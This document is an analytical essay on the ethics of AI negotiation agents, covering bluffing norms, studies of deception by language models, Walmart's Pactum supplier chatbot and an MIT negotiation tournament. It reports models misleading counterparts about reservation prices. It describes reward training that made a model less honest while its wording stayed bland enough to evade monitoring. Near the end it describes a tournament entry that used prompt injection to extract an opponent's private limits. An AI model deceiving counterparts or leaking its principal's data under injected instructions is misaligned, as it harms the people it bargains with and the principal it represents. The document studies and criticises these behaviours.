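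The terms of the deal don't show that the agent bluffed. Nash's product of gains is 10 × 6 = 60 for the deal they made and 5 × 8 = 40 for the one with a hat each, so the deal reached by bluffing ranks higher under his rule. The agent stated nothing false, but its offer suggested an interest it didn't have. The person was arguably less truthful, since they said the ball was worth nothing to them when it was worth 2 points.

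### Carr and the poker table

The best-known defence of this sort of behaviour is Albert Carr's "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968, which compares business to poker. Nobody calls a poker player dishonest for betting heavily on a weak hand, because everybody at the table knows that bluffing is part of the game, although a player who marks the cards is a cheat. Carr thought that business likewise has different ethics from private life, and that a company may bluff for profit as long as it stays within the law. He borrowed the statesman Henry Taylor's idea that a falsehood ceases to be one when all sides understand that nobody expects the truth.

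Daryl Koehn criticized the comparison between business and games in "Business and Game-Playing: The False Analogy" (1997). For bargaining, the important difference seems to be choice. Poker players choose to play and can limit what they stake, whereas most people have to find a job and somewhere to live, and many of them have never learned the rules the other side is playing by.

In "Second Thoughts about Bluffing" (1993), Thomas Carson argued that negotiators may usually misstate their position if they have good reason to think that the other party is doing the same, and usually may not if they lack such a reason. This justification is closer to self-defence than to poker because it depends on how the particular counterpart behaves, so a general belief that "everyone does it" isn't enough. Fritz Allhoff, in "Business Bluffing Reconsidered" (2003), instead defended bluffing by arguing that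 negotiators themselves could reasonably endorse it.

Carr's argument fits the Facebook experiment fairly well, since the crowdworkers had agreed to play a game for points. It fits much less well when a company's agent bargains with a customer who has never haggled.

### Silence, bluffs and lies about the goods

The debate is easier to follow if three cases are kept separate. Suppose a seller would accept $50 for a bicycle, and a buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price. The seller could decline to answer, could falsely say "I can't go below $70", or could answer truthfully but then lie that the frame has never cracked.

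Declining to answer leaves the buyer no worse informed. The false minimum may cost the buyer part of the surplus, but the buyer still knows what the bicycle is worth to them and what another one would cost. The lie about the frame is worse because it misleads the buyer about what the bicycle is worth to them. A buyer who believes it may pay $70 for something they would not have wanted at $20, and will think the deal beats their no-deal alternative when it doesn't.

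The false minimum can still do harm. A buyer who can pay only $65 may believe it and leave, and then both sides lose a deal they would have preferred to no deal.

Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The official comment adds that lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side. It also says that negotiators, by accepted convention, ordinarily do not treat estimates of price or value, or statements about what settlement a party would accept, as statements of material fact.

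Under the association's Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), a plaintiff's lawyer may insist that the client won't settle for less than $200 when the client would take $150. But an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee while knowing that it would cost $20. Both statements are false and meant to influence the terms, but the second concerns a fact about the world that the union might reasonably rely on.

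Claims about alternatives are harder to classify. The opinion allows a buyer to overstate its confidence that it can find other suppliers. An invented rival bid is more specific, and in *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952) the highest court in Massachusetts held that a tenant could sue over a landlord's allegedly false claim that somebody else had offered a higher rent. The seller's agent makes a similar claim when it says it has a $78 offer for the bicycle.

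The lawyers' rule excuses false minimums because of a convention, so, like Carr's argument, it depends on the listener knowing not to believe them. That is a reasonable assumption about another lawyer, but a much less safe one about a consumer in a chat window.

### Lying where nobody has invited trust

The 2021 paper *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* uses shared conventions to test whether software may lie. It defines lying as asserting something the speaker doesn't believe. On this account, a lie is wrong if it breaches trust, which happens when the conventions of the setting made it rational for the listener to think the speaker was inviting them to rely on its word. Without such an invitation, the lie is permissible.

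The paper illustrates this with a used-car dealer who says the car can't be bought for less than $25,000 in the area and then offers it at $24,500. The customer falsely claims a budget of $20,000. Neither expects the other to believe such statements, so neither lie is wrong. But it would be wrong for the dealer to falsely say that mechanics have recently certified the airbags, because customers can expect to rely on what a dealer tells them about safety.

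I don't think the first example is as clear-cut as it looks. A statement about what a car sells for "in this area" is a claim about the customer's other options, and a customer could sensibly rely on it. It is more like the invented rival bid than the false minimum.

The paper also argues that an agent that never lies can leave both sides worse off. In its example, a car dealer whose true minimum is $32,000 says so immediately. The customer assumes this is an opening position, offers $26,000, and leaves feeling slighted. The dealer could instead have opened at $35,000, without calling it the lowest price, and then come down, giving the customer the expected concession without lying. If the customer could never have paid $32,000, the dealer's honesty made neither side worse off, because there was no price both could accept.

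In the paper's economic model, a company gains from exaggeration only to the extent that customers give weight to what its agent says. Customers who ignore the agent's claims are unaffected, and those who know how much it exaggerates can subtract that amount. This reasoning applies to people who know what to expect. If a lie gets more money out of a particular customer, that customer presumably gave it some weight.

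The paper suggests that bluffing about price may be acceptable in the United States but not in a Scandinavian country, where negotiators may expect full disclosure from the start. Suppose a buyer who has just moved from Scandinavia to the United States doesn't know the American custom, so she asks a dealer's agent for its lowest price and believes the answer.

The paper treats an invitation to trust as partly an objective matter of convention, so local custom would probably excuse the lie. But it allows bluffs partly because the parties have implicitly consented to them and know the risk, and neither is true of her. That reason justifies bluffing only people who actually know the custom, which is a narrower permission than the definition gives.

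An agent may have trouble telling who those people are. The paper notes that a chatbot lacks the gestures and facial expressions that help people negotiate, and it proposes surveys to learn when customers trust an agent. Surveys would help, but they describe groups rather than individual customers. If 900 of an agent's 1,000 customers don't take its stated minimum at face value, the convention looks well established, but the agent still misleads the other 100.

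People may trust software more than a car dealer, even about prices, perhaps because they imagine that it is reading a figure from a database. The paper leaves this open as an empirical question. If people do trust software more, an agent that identifies itself as a machine invites that trust, and bluffs that were permissible become wrong, while the same bluffs stay permissible if the agent passes for a human dealer, because people are already suspicious of dealers. The test then gives a company a reason to hide the machine, which can't be right. A legal duty to disclose would remove that option, but the account would still need a further principle against deceiving people about who is speaking.

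*Truthful AI* (2021) proposes a stricter standard. It defines a lie as a false statement chosen for the speaker's benefit with little or no effort to make it truthful, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids falsehoods. Neither definition depends on what the listener expects. An agent that followed this standard could withhold its minimum but couldn't misstate it, so the newcomer would be safe from the false minimum. The company would lose fairly little, since its agent could still open high and stay silent. But the standard would not stop the Facebook agent from pretending to want the books, because an offer is neither true nor false.

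### What people let their agents do

A designer could avoid choosing between these standards by letting each user decide how honest their agent should be. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, tested what users would choose. They asked Americans recruited online to rate 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Their deception score combined misrepresentation, withholding information, and strategic displays of anger or disappointment.

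In the first study, 741 people imagined negotiating over something important, such as a house. Acceptance of deception averaged 4.17 among those who imagined programming an agent and 3.86 among those who imagined negotiating in person. The gap came mainly from inexperienced negotiators, while experienced ones accepted deception about equally in either case. A second study with 173 people found a gap in the same direction, but it was too small to rule out chance.

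Earlier work by Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people act more fairly through agents. In those experiments people had to specify a response to every possible offer, whereas Mell and colleagues asked about tactics in general. Mell and colleagues suggest that a general tactic may be easier to rationalise. If so, that would be a good reason to show users concrete cases before asking what they authorise.

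Across all three studies, people accepted withholding information (about 5.1 to 5.2) far more readily than misrepresentation (3.5 to 3.8). This resembles the lawyers' distinction between silence and false statements, although people were less willing than lawyers to excuse misstating one's goals. None of the 17 tactics involved lying about the goods.

The third study tested whether experience changes these choices. After rating the tactics as instructions for their own agent, 190 people spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with what they believed was another participant's agent. It was really one of four that the researchers had built. Two were tough, claiming nearly everything at first and conceding slowly, and two made balanced offers. One of each pair was polite and the other rude. None of them lied or withheld information. Participants then rated the tactics again. Mell, Lucas and Gratch,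 in *Welcome to the Real World*, their 2018 report of the same experiment, give the results by tactic:

| Endorsement (1 to 7) | Before tough agent | After tough agent | Before fair agent | After fair agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 3.50 |
| Combined deception score | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.99 |

People who had met a tough agent became more willing to endorse deception relative to those who had met a fair one (p = .02 for the difference between the two changes). Rudeness had no reliable effect. The tough agents earned more than the fair ones, 36.6 points compared with 32.0, but Mell and colleagues found that this did not explain the change in attitudes.

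On the combined score, the rise after tough agents was not significant by itself (p = .16), while the fall after fair agents was (p = .03). So it may be at least as accurate to say that fair treatment made people more honest. The two groups also started slightly apart, which could account for some of the movement. Participants only answered a questionnaire, and none of them watched their agent lie to a person and then decided whether to let it continue.

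### Whether the agent should go along with it

Young (2020), in *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics*, reads the research as suggesting that designers should make agents more deceptive after a tough negotiation. Mell and colleagues are less specific but warn that users may be dissatisfied with agents that ignore their preferences about tactics. There is a serious argument behind this, since the agent represents its principal and a scrupulous agent may do badly against unscrupulous ones. If a person may bluff on their own behalf, it seems odd that their software should refuse to.

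Under Carson's principle, this experiment doesn't support that conclusion. He allows misstatements in response to misstatements, but the tough agents made none and only asked for a lot. The next counterpart may not even have been tough, so an agent that carried the user's resentment into that negotiation would be deceiving someone who had done nothing to provoke it.

If a ten-minute conversation can shift the preference, it also seems a poor guide to what the user wants in the long run. A company could exploit this by having its agents bargain harshly, then selling users more ruthless agents.

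A client may tell a lawyer to conceal the lowest acceptable settlement, but can't make it permissible for the lawyer to lie about a material fact. The same division would suit bargaining agents, which could accept an instruction to hide the principal's limit or open high, but refuse to invent a rival bid or lie about the goods. Whether an agent may misstate the limit is contested. I would have it refuse, at least when it bargains with consumers, because silence protects the principal nearly as well and the agent can't tell which consumers know that negotiators customarily bluff about their limits. The argument for refusing is weaker between two companies that routinely bluff. Anthropic has reportedly consulted law firms about negotiating norms, which suggests that developers have not settled the matter either.

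### Current language models

Current models mislead counterparts without being told to. *Used Car Salesbots?* paired copies of five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in 320 negotiations per model over cheap groceries and household goods. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also scored each agent's honesty about its own reservation price, giving 0 for an outright lie, 1 for a misleading but technically true statement, and 2 for withholding information without lying.

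When one agent knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own, the informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. They seldom lied outright. One rice seller with a minimum of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a "fair price". In another negotiation, where neither side knew the other's price, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about a dollar above its real one.

Misleading the other side brought no advantage. Informed sellers got only 28 to 42 per cent of the surplus, and informed buyers 32 to 37 per cent, apparently because they moved towards the ambitious offers of counterparts who knew less. In one failed negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a GPT-5.1 buyer made a false claim about cost to a Claude Sonnet 5 seller. The seller rejected a final price that would have given it a gain of 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. This is a single illustrative conversation, so it can't show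 how often this happens or whether the false claim caused the deal to fail.

Training for profit made matters worse, as it had in 2017. *Used Car Salesbots?* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its own share of the surplus. Sellers trained this way got better prices, and their honesty scores fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version the average price exceeded the buyer's reservation value, so buyers did worse than if they had walked away. In a related version, in which a single model learned both roles, the messages stayed bland while the offers moved past what the other side should have accepted, which someone monitoring only the wording could easily miss.

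These scores concern reservation prices, the subject on which Carr and the lawyers' rule are most permissive. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tested somewhat older models on lies about the goods. In one task, a model that knows a house's true features tries to persuade a buyer to view it. In one example, the model describes a small house as quite spacious.

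Their measure, belief misalignment, compares how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth before and after the conversation. Suppose the agent doesn't want the books, but the listener goes from 50 per cent sure that it does to 90 per cent sure. The error has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, so the agent has misled the listener even if every sentence was true. Dividing the increase by the number of the agent's messages gives the score before rescaling. The measure would catch the feigned interest that a ban on false statements misses. It also matched human ratings of deception better than counting falsehoods did, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.61, though the ratings covered only 60 conversations.

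Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small Llama model with a penalty for misleading the buyer about the house. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. Its score for the seller's task was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though scores varied a lot between conversations. The researchers don't regard this as a significant sacrifice, but a company that pays for sales might.

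## Walmart's automated supplier talks and deals with a weaker party

Walmart uses an automated agent to negotiate real contracts with its suppliers, whereas people in most of the experiments described so far bargained over points or imaginary goods and lost little by walking away. The agent comes from Pactum, a company founded in 2019 by three Estonians.

Purchasing departments at large companies normally negotiate only with their major suppliers, who account for about a fifth of all suppliers and four fifths of the budget, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. The rest, known as the "long tail", get a standard contract they can't change. A chatbot can bargain with these suppliers at low cost, so for many of them it replaced that contract rather than a human negotiator.

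### How the chatbot bargains

The buyer's staff choose which suppliers to approach and decide in advance what they would trade. They might pay sooner in return for a discount, replace a clause that lets the buyer end the contract at any time with a promise of 60 days' written notice, or offer the supplier a chance to sell more products in larger volumes. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, adds that Pactum's negotiation experts ask the client about its targets for price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, and about limits it won't cross, and that the answers become the agent's mandate.

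The chatbot then asks the supplier's representative questions to find out which terms matter most to them. It looks for the package worth most to the client while trying to leave the supplier with a satisfactory deal. It also repeats people's words back to them so they feel listened to.

Once the talks begin, the buyer's staff leave the negotiating to the tool. MIT Sloan Management Review calls the outcomes "deterministic", meaning that the tool cannot agree to terms nobody planned for. The MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought items without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk an expert approves the final agreement.

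A supplier can make counteroffers, take its time and decline. It is less clear whether it can reach a person. Pactum promises clients on its sales page, *Capture savings your team could never reach*, that anything outside their limits goes to their own team. That protects the buyer, but the page describes no equivalent route for suppliers.

### What Walmart gained

Walmart first tested the chatbot in Canada, with suppliers of goods and services it uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The main published account is a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article by Remko van Hoek and co-authors. One co-author, Michael DeWitt, was Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, so the account is not fully independent of the company.

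*AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the Association for Supply Chain Management, reports the results second-hand. Walmart reached agreement with 64 per cent of participating suppliers, against a goal of 20 per cent, in an average of 11 days. It saved 1.5 per cent and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Some retellings say it extended them by 35 days, which would be a much larger concession.

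Later accounts, including PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, give different figures:

| Account | Suppliers that agreed | Average saving | Suppliers' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian pilot, from ASCM | 64% | 1.5% | Over 80% found it straightforward |
| Company release, from PYMNTS | 68% | 3% | 83% found it easy to use |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | Not given | 7–10% | 67% found it easy to use; 83% liked being able to counteroffer |

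The savings may cover different periods and groups of suppliers, so the rising figures don't show that the chatbot became a better negotiator. Sources also give the same 83 per cent as the answer to two different questions. On a third question, Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cites a Bloomberg report that about 75 per cent of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human, while Pactum puts the share at 82 per cent.

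Even if these opinions are accurate, they are weak evidence that suppliers gained, because a supplier that had never been allowed to negotiate could like the chatbot and still get a poor deal. Showing a gain would require comparing a supplier's profits under the old and new terms, and none of these accounts does that.

Those results are several years old, and most information about current use comes from Pactum. MH&L News' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025) describes companies as moving step by step from manual negotiation towards systems that close deals themselves. Investors put another $54 million into Pactum in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pactum raises $54M for its procurement automation platform* (2025). Pactum claims that more than 50 enterprises have used its agents in over 50,000 supplier negotiations, including more than 2,500 at Honeywell. Modern Retail's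 *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that Walmart has used the agents to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers, but the source is again Pactum's website. Such claims call for some caution, because Van Hoek's later survey of procurement professionals about AI found a significant gap between what the industry promises and what companies achieve, according to the Walton College of Business' *Dean's Report*.

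### Trades and transfers

Pactum argues that bargaining over several terms together creates more value because "both sides improve their position". This can be true, for example, with payment dates.

Suppose a small supplier sells a retailer $100,000 of goods a year. The supplier borrows at 12 per cent and the retailer at 5 per cent. If the retailer pays 30 days later, it owes the supplier about $8,200 more at any given time, which costs the supplier $986 a year in interest and saves the retailer $411. Paying 30 days earlier has the opposite effect. The table compares some possible changes with leaving the contract alone.

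| Change to the contract | Retailer | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment 30 days earlier, 0.7% discount | +$289 | +$286 | +$575 |
| Payment 30 days earlier, 1.5% discount | +$1,089 | −$514 | +$575 |
| 1.5% discount, nothing in return | +$1,500 | −$1,500 | $0 |
| Payment 30 days later, nothing in return | +$411 | −$986 | −$575 |

Both sides gain from the first deal because waiting for money costs the retailer less than it costs the supplier. The second deal has the same form, but the supplier loses more from the discount than it gains from early payment. The discount with nothing in return only moves money from the supplier to the retailer. Late payment is worse because the supplier loses more than the retailer gains. A purchasing department that counted only its own gains would record all four as successes.

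Pactum advertises several of these kinds of deal. It tells buyers that taking ten more days to pay on $1 billion of spending frees about $27 million, money their suppliers would otherwise have had. In another example, the agent asks a supplier for a 2 per cent year-end discount and accepts the supplier's offer of 1.5 per cent, apparently giving nothing in return.

In other cases, whether the supplier benefits depends on what a promise is worth. In one illustration, a supplier who used to be paid after 30 days agrees to wait 75 days in return for an invitation to bid whenever the buyer seeks proposals, which doesn't guarantee any sales. The longer wait would cost the supplier in the table about $1,480 a year. If it makes 10 per cent profit on sales, the invitations would have to bring in about $14,800 of extra sales a year to cover that cost.

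The Canadian averages don't show which kind of deal was common. A lower price and later payment both favour Walmart, but suppliers may have received better notice periods or more business in exchange. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that suppliers did gain these benefits, or earlier payment. Judging whether the gains were adequate compensation requires putting a value on them.

### What a dependent supplier can refuse

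The supplier in the table would be $1,500 better off refusing the year-end discount if doing so left the old contract safely in place. It might still agree because it is afraid of losing the customer.

Suppose the contract earns a supplier $10,000 a year in profit that it could not replace, and agreeing to the discount would keep the contract safe. The discount is then worth giving if refusing carries more than a 15 per cent chance of losing the contract. A second supplier that could replace $8,000 of the same profit through other customers should refuse unless that chance is above 75 per cent. Both are free to type "no", but the second has less to fear from doing so because losing the contract would reduce its profit by only $2,000 a year.

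This can happen without the chatbot threatening anyone. A supplier judges its no-deal alternative partly by what it expects the retailer to do next, and the retailer can leave that unclear. ASCM mentions that Walmart had recently warned suppliers it would resist price increases, which is unlikely to have made refusing feel safer.

Some suppliers evidently could refuse, since 36 per cent of those in the pilot reached no agreement. A supplier with a small Walmart contract also isn't necessarily small or dependent on Walmart. A national vehicle-leasing firm might sell Walmart very little and have hundreds of other customers. The pilot figures don't separate firms like that from a workshop that sells Walmart most of what it makes.

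A human buyer has to spend time asking again after a refusal, but Pactum's clients can relaunch talks "in one click" with suppliers who declined, so a refusal may protect a supplier only until the next campaign.

### Mutually advantageous exploitation

A dependent supplier that gives the discount may be better off than if it had lost the contract. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates his view with a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both people gain, since the hiker would die without the water, but the seller has taken unfair advantage and left the hiker worse off than a fair deal would have.

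The fair price is hard to determine. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, a price of $1,000 gives the hiker 99.9 per cent of the surplus. By the obvious standard of an equal split, the hiker is then exploiting the seller. Nash's rule, with satisfaction measured in money, would give a price of about $500,000.

Wertheimer instead asked what the price would be in a competitive market where neither side lacked information or was under undue pressure. Competition from other water sellers would bring the price down to a few dollars, however desperate the hiker was. For Walmart's supplier, the test compares Walmart's terms with those the supplier could get if several similar retailers wanted its carts. If those retailers would pay full price after 30 days, then by this test it is unfair for Walmart to get a discount for nothing in return only because the supplier can't afford to lose its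 business.

This standard judges each transaction separately and ignores how rich or poor the two parties otherwise are. Kuyumcuoğlu notes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that the philosopher Ruth Sample considers it conservative because it relies on markets. Real market terms can't simply replace the imagined ones. ASCM reports that Target and Amazon were also demanding discounts, so the usual terms may reflect the same weakness among suppliers.

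Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters how the weaker side became weak. Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, so a supplier that chose to rely on one customer would not count as exploited. Matt Zwolinski replies with the example of a traveller stranded in the desert through poor planning, whose rescuer demands everything the traveller owns. The demand seems unfair even though the traveller is to blame. A middle position is that bad planning can justify somewhat worse terms, but not whatever terms the stronger side demands, and this seems right for suppliers too. Otherwise a supplier would have either no reason to avoid depending on one buyer or no protection once it did.

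### Whether to forbid such deals

Walmart has no duty to negotiate with every small supplier, and before the chatbot it mostly didn't. According to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, offering such a supplier a deal that it accepts and benefits from therefore can't be worse than not negotiating with it. Most theorists of exploitation doubt this claim, but a practical version is harder to dismiss. Allen Wood warns that banning exploitative deals may leave vulnerable people with "an even worse fate than being exploited". For example, a ban on early-payment discounts for small suppliers would deprive the supplier in the table of a deal worth $286 a year.

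But this defence covers only deals that leave the supplier better off than if the retailer had never approached it. A year-end discount given out of fear does not qualify, because the supplier would have preferred not to be asked by Walmart.

Limiting the terms of a deal can also help the weaker party when banning the deal would hurt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rescuer with no competitors, who may accept a reasonable fee if the law forbids an exorbitant one. The retailer in the table gains from early payment at any discount above $411, so it would still have a reason to make the deal under a $700 cap but not under a $400 cap. A legislator would have trouble setting the right cap because borrowing costs differ from firm to firm.

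A designer has an easier task, since an agent can offer better terms without anybody forbidding the deal. The first change would be to how success is measured. In 2021, according to Kahn, one of Pactum's pricing plans gave the company 25 per cent of the client's first-year gains. Unless the parties subtract the cost of what the client gives up, Pactum earns at least as much from a discount obtained for nothing as from the same discount exchanged for early payment. An agent that also estimated the supplier's gain could distinguish these discounts and reject packages that leave the supplier worse off than under its current contract.

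The designer also has to decide how the agent may use what it learns. John Locke thought a merchant could charge the going rate in a town short of corn, but could not charge a ship's captain in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. Pactum advertises proposals based on each supplier's circumstances. An agent that learns a supplier is short of cash could offer early payment or exploit the shortage to demand a larger discount. Locke's principle would allow the early payment but not the larger discount. The agent could choose which terms to offer based on the supplier's needs, but set the price based on what similar suppliers get.

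Buyers have some commercial reason to be accommodating. In the experiment described in *Brave new procurement deals*, suppliers trusted a chatbot with collaborative instructions more than one with competitive ones, were more satisfied with the outcome and were keener to deal with it again. As with PRISMA, though, a designer would still need to measure what suppliers got.

None of this makes refusal safe unless Walmart cooperates. It could promise suppliers who decline that their current terms will continue for a fixed period, bar the agent from asking again during that period, and name a person they can contact. Walmart would lose the discounts that suppliers now give only because they are afraid to refuse, but it could still make every trade that benefits both sides.

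## The MIT competition and whether hard bargaining pays

Companies would find it easier to give up discounts like these if hard bargaining lost them money overall. In 2025, MIT researchers ran a competition that seemed to show that it does, at least when both negotiators are software.

### Why openness is risky

Lax and Sebenius wrote in *The Manager as Negotiator* that every negotiator faces a dilemma, because revealing one's priorities is risky but also makes good trades easier to find.

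In the first section, the client and contractor get 60 points each by trading early delivery for payment up front. Suppose each can either be open about its priorities or hide them and claim as much as possible. If both are open, they find the trade. If both hide their priorities, they split each issue halfway and get 40 each. If only the contractor is open, the client learns how much early payment matters to the contractor. The client can then pretend to care about the payment date too, and agree to pay only half up front in return for early delivery, which gives the client 70 points and the contractor 30.

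| Client's points, contractor's points | Contractor is open | Contractor only claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Client is open** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Client only claims** | 70, 30 | 40, 40 |

The client and the contractor face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 10 points more by claiming, whatever the other does, so if both follow their own interest they end up with 40 each when they could have had 60.

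The table assumes that the parties always reach a deal, but hard bargaining can end the talks. If an open contractor walks away from a claiming client with probability *f*, the client averages 70 × (1 − *f*) points, which is less than 60 when *f* is above one in seven. Whether hard bargaining is worthwhile therefore depends on how often it drives the other side away, which researchers can measure in a tournament.

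### How the competition worked

Michelle Vaccaro, Michael Caosun, Harang Ju, Sinan Aral and Jared Curhan released their results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. According to the Program on Negotiation, a consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts, they were inspired by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had invited people to submit strategies that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another.

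The competition attracted 278 people from more than 40 countries, and almost a third described their negotiating experience as considerable or extensive. Entrants wrote their agent's instructions, or prompt, in ordinary language. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The organisers told the model to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the entrant's advice, so that differences between agents would come from the prompts.

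In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. Entrants could then revise their prompts, and 197 agents went on to a final round, where they negotiated the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent met every other agent twice in each of these three scenarios, once in each role, for a total of 38,612 negotiations per scenario (197 × 196). Including the preliminary round, there were 180,098 negotiations.

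The chair's seller could get $40 for it from a store, and the buyer could get a similar one for $120, so they had a surplus of $80 to divide. The two contracts covered several issues, and an agent could earn up to 3,500 points from each, or 500 if the talks failed.

The researchers recorded how much each agent gained for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how satisfied the counterpart was and how many messages the talks took. Entrants knew these criteria in advance. Since the counterparts were language models, a model also filled in the satisfaction questionnaire. In a separate check, the researchers had a model rate 228 transcripts of negotiations involving people as the person might have. Its ratings correlated at 0.58 with the people's own, which is a fair match but not nearly close enough to replace asking them.

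To measure style, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant pursuing one's own interests assertively or forcefully. One researcher scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and the two sets of scores agreed well. A prompt could score high on both measures. The one for Therapist 2.0, for example, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. The scores describe what the entrant asked for, which may differ from how the agent behaved.

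### What warmth and dominance achieved

MIT Sloan's press release *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. The regression results support this but also show that the advantage came almost entirely from one source.

The table compares agents whose prompts differed by 50 points in warmth or dominance. "Unclear" marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

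| Outcome | Average, all talks | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain, chair | $28 | +$3 | Unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Own points, employment | 1,634 | +112 | −33 | Unclear | +28 |
| Own points, rental | 1,900 | +226 | −90 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Joint points, employment | 3,267 | +338 | Unclear | Unclear | −7 |
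| Joint points, rental | 3,807 | +522 | Unclear | Unclear | −17 |

Agents reached a deal in only 68 per cent of the chair negotiations, 69 per cent of the employment ones and 63 per cent of the rental ones. An extra 50 points of warmth went with a deal rate roughly 8 to 12 percentage points higher, depending on the scenario.

Dominance had no clear effect on whether agents reached a deal. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse, but the regressions suggest that a lack of warmth caused the impasses, since an agent could press its interests firmly without losing deals if it was also friendly. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, by about two messages for every 50 points of dominance, and long conversations were more likely to fail.

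Warm agents created more joint value only because they made more deals. A completed employment contract was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, compared with 1,000 if they failed to agree, and the agents' styles hardly affected this total. The division of points varied much more. Across completed employment contracts, the typical spread was about 87 in joint points and about 420 in one agent's own points. The competition was therefore a good test of whether agents could close a deal, but a much weaker test of the first half of the dilemma, the claim that openness helps people discover better trades.

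When they reached a deal, warm agents claimed less of the value in both contract scenarios, and dominant agents claimed more in the chair and employment scenarios. Warm agents still did better overall because failing to reach a deal lost much more value than accepting a slightly worse split.

Warmth helped the other side even more than the agent itself. In the rental scenario, an agent with 50 more points of warmth earned about 230 extra points for itself and 325 for its counterpart. This partly resembles the two-by-two table, where being open also helps the counterpart more than oneself. But in the table the negotiator loses 10 points by being open, while in the tournament warmth left the agent better off.

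In the chair scenario, a 50-point increase in warmth raised the counterpart's satisfaction by about a quarter of a point, from an average of 5.0. Among completed deals, the difference was only about a hundredth of a point, because counterparts rated nearly all of them around 5.7, regardless of the agent or the price. The questionnaire mostly measured whether there had been a deal, so we can't use it to judge whether warm agents treated anyone fairly.

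One sale by Therapist 2.0 shows why that matters. Its creator told it to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned "to get every drop of value you can". A buyer mentioned early on that a local store had a similar chair for $120. The agent sympathised, asked about the buyer's plans for the chair, and sold it for $126 with a small cushion. The buyer called this a "great compromise". Unless the cushion was worth at least $6, the buyer would have been better off going to the store.

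The agent called The Art of the Deal, prompted to lie, threaten and win at all costs, did worse for itself. In one negotiation, a buyer offered it $125 for the same chair. It held out for $140, the buyer left, and it got nothing. Both buyers offered more than they needed to, which suggests the opposition was weak.

These results are correlations, because warmth was not assigned to prompts at random. Entrants who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1 per cent or less of the variation in what agents earned from individual negotiations. The overall winner, NegoMate, was instructed to analyse its goals, limits and likely trades before making offers, and to keep this analysis from its opponent. It earned the most points in the contract scenarios and ranked second for counterpart satisfaction.

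Entrants apparently didn't expect warmth to help. After the first round, the 157 who competed in both rounds made their prompts colder and more dominant on average, even though warmth was associated with better results in that round. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure may have caused the change. If companies react the same way, they could make their agents harsher without earning more.

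### A tactic that works only on software

The entry that came second in value claimed used prompt injection, which is sending text that the opposing model treats as an instruction. This got its opponents to disclose private information about the terms they would accept. But the entry ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall score.

It would be harsh to call this entry unethical, since the entrants were playing a game and no real principal lost money. The tactic would be much harder to defend in a commercial negotiation. Carr's defence of bluffing and the lawyers' rule on false minimums both assume a listener who hears a claim and decides how much to believe, but prompt injection bypasses that decision. No custom implies that principals have accepted the risk, either, and many will never have heard of prompt injection.

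Tricking an agent into revealing its principal's limit doesn't fit neatly under manipulation either, since the principal may be asleep when it happens. The closest human comparison might be tricking an assistant at the other company into forwarding a confidential file. We would normally call that a breach of confidence, and it would be wrong even if the resulting price were fair.

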